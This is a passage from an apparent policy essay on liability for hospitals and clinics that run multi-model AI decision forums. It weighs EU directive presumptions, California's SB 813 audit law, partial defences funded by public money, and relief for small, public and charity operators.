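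Disclosure might reveal that a developer had skipped tests on elderly patients, but it wouldn't prove that the developer's model had changed the forum's decision. Under another of the directive's presumptions, if a claimant has established that a product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, a court must presume that the defect caused the injury. If the updated model tended to rank elderly patients too low, and an elderly patient then waited too long, the hospital group would have a reasonable case. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the other two models would have reached the same decision.

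With the checks in place, disclosure would lead the developer to retrain its model only if recourse then succeeded for more than 60% of the harm that retraining would prevent. That threshold would be 3% if a hundred forums used the model. Developers might also stop supplying medical forums. Requiring developers to share test results before a convener chooses its models might do more good, since it would help conveners avoid unsafe models without a lawsuit.

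### A defence for conveners that meet standards

California recently considered a defence of this kind for AI. An early version of bill SB 813 would have protected defendants in personal injury and property damage cases if a private organisation had certified the AI model or application before the injury. The organisation would have needed approval from the state's Attorney General. The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct.

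The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of that version, objected that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they aren't responsible for. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree on liability, both opposed the bill.

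The final law is much weaker. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text, says the governor approved it on 9 September 2026. If a defendant's AI system has passed an audit under one of the law's standards, this is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim that the system caused harm. Audits are voluntary. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the law takes effect on 1 January, but the state has until 2028 to develop the criteria for auditors.

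Evidence of an audit can help a company defend itself against a claim of carelessness. It wouldn't help a convener under the default, because a convener is liable whether or not it was careless, so it would need an actual defence. If the standards required the independent check, a complete defence would reduce the hospital group's cost to $200,000 plus the cost of testing and logging. The forum would stay open, but the patient would bear the remaining $500,000, much as under negligence law. The group would also have no financial reason to do anything the standards didn't require.

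A partial defence looks better. Suppose a convener that met the standards paid half of each loss and a public fund paid the other half, while a convener that didn't meet them paid everything. The hospital group would pay $450,000, so it could spend up to $150,000 a year on testing and logging before the forum became unprofitable. Patients would still receive full compensation. Requiring complete logs would also help investigators trace more injuries to particular models.

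The standards would need to cover changes to the forum's models. A certificate for three particular models is of little use after one of them changes, and the hospital group's forum might change 12 times a year. The early version of SB 813 required certifiers to define which updates would trigger a new certification. The final law requires the state to consider whether auditors are independent of the companies they assess. Auditors may charge those companies market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. Rules on retesting and auditor independence would both suit forums, though retesting after every update could easily use up the $150,000.

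### Small and public conveners

Relief for a small clinic shouldn't reduce what its injured patients can claim, because they lose as much from an injury as patients at a large hospital. The European directive's relief for small software suppliers is a useful model, because it limits recourse against the suppliers without limiting injured people's claims. The directive includes a supplier's partner and linked companies when deciding whether it is small. A similar rule for conveners would stop a hospital group from putting its forum in a tiny subsidiary to qualify for relief.

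A fund could compensate the clinic's patients and charge the clinic a regular contribution. The clinic that makes 1,000 decisions a year could afford a contribution that covered its expected claims. But a fixed contribution wouldn't reward the clinic for being careful, so the fund would have to require the checks.

A large public hospital can predict its losses fairly well and doesn't need protection from a single claim. Exempting it would save taxpayers money only by leaving injured patients without compensation. The case for relief is instead that most of the forum's benefit goes to patients, while the damages come out of the hospital's budget. The government could pay half of each award from central funds, which would leave the hospital with enough of the loss to make checking worthwhile.

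Halving the bill wouldn't be enough for a charity that gives free advice and earns nothing from its forum. A fund would have to cover nearly the whole loss, and the forum's safety would then depend mainly on testing and logging standards.
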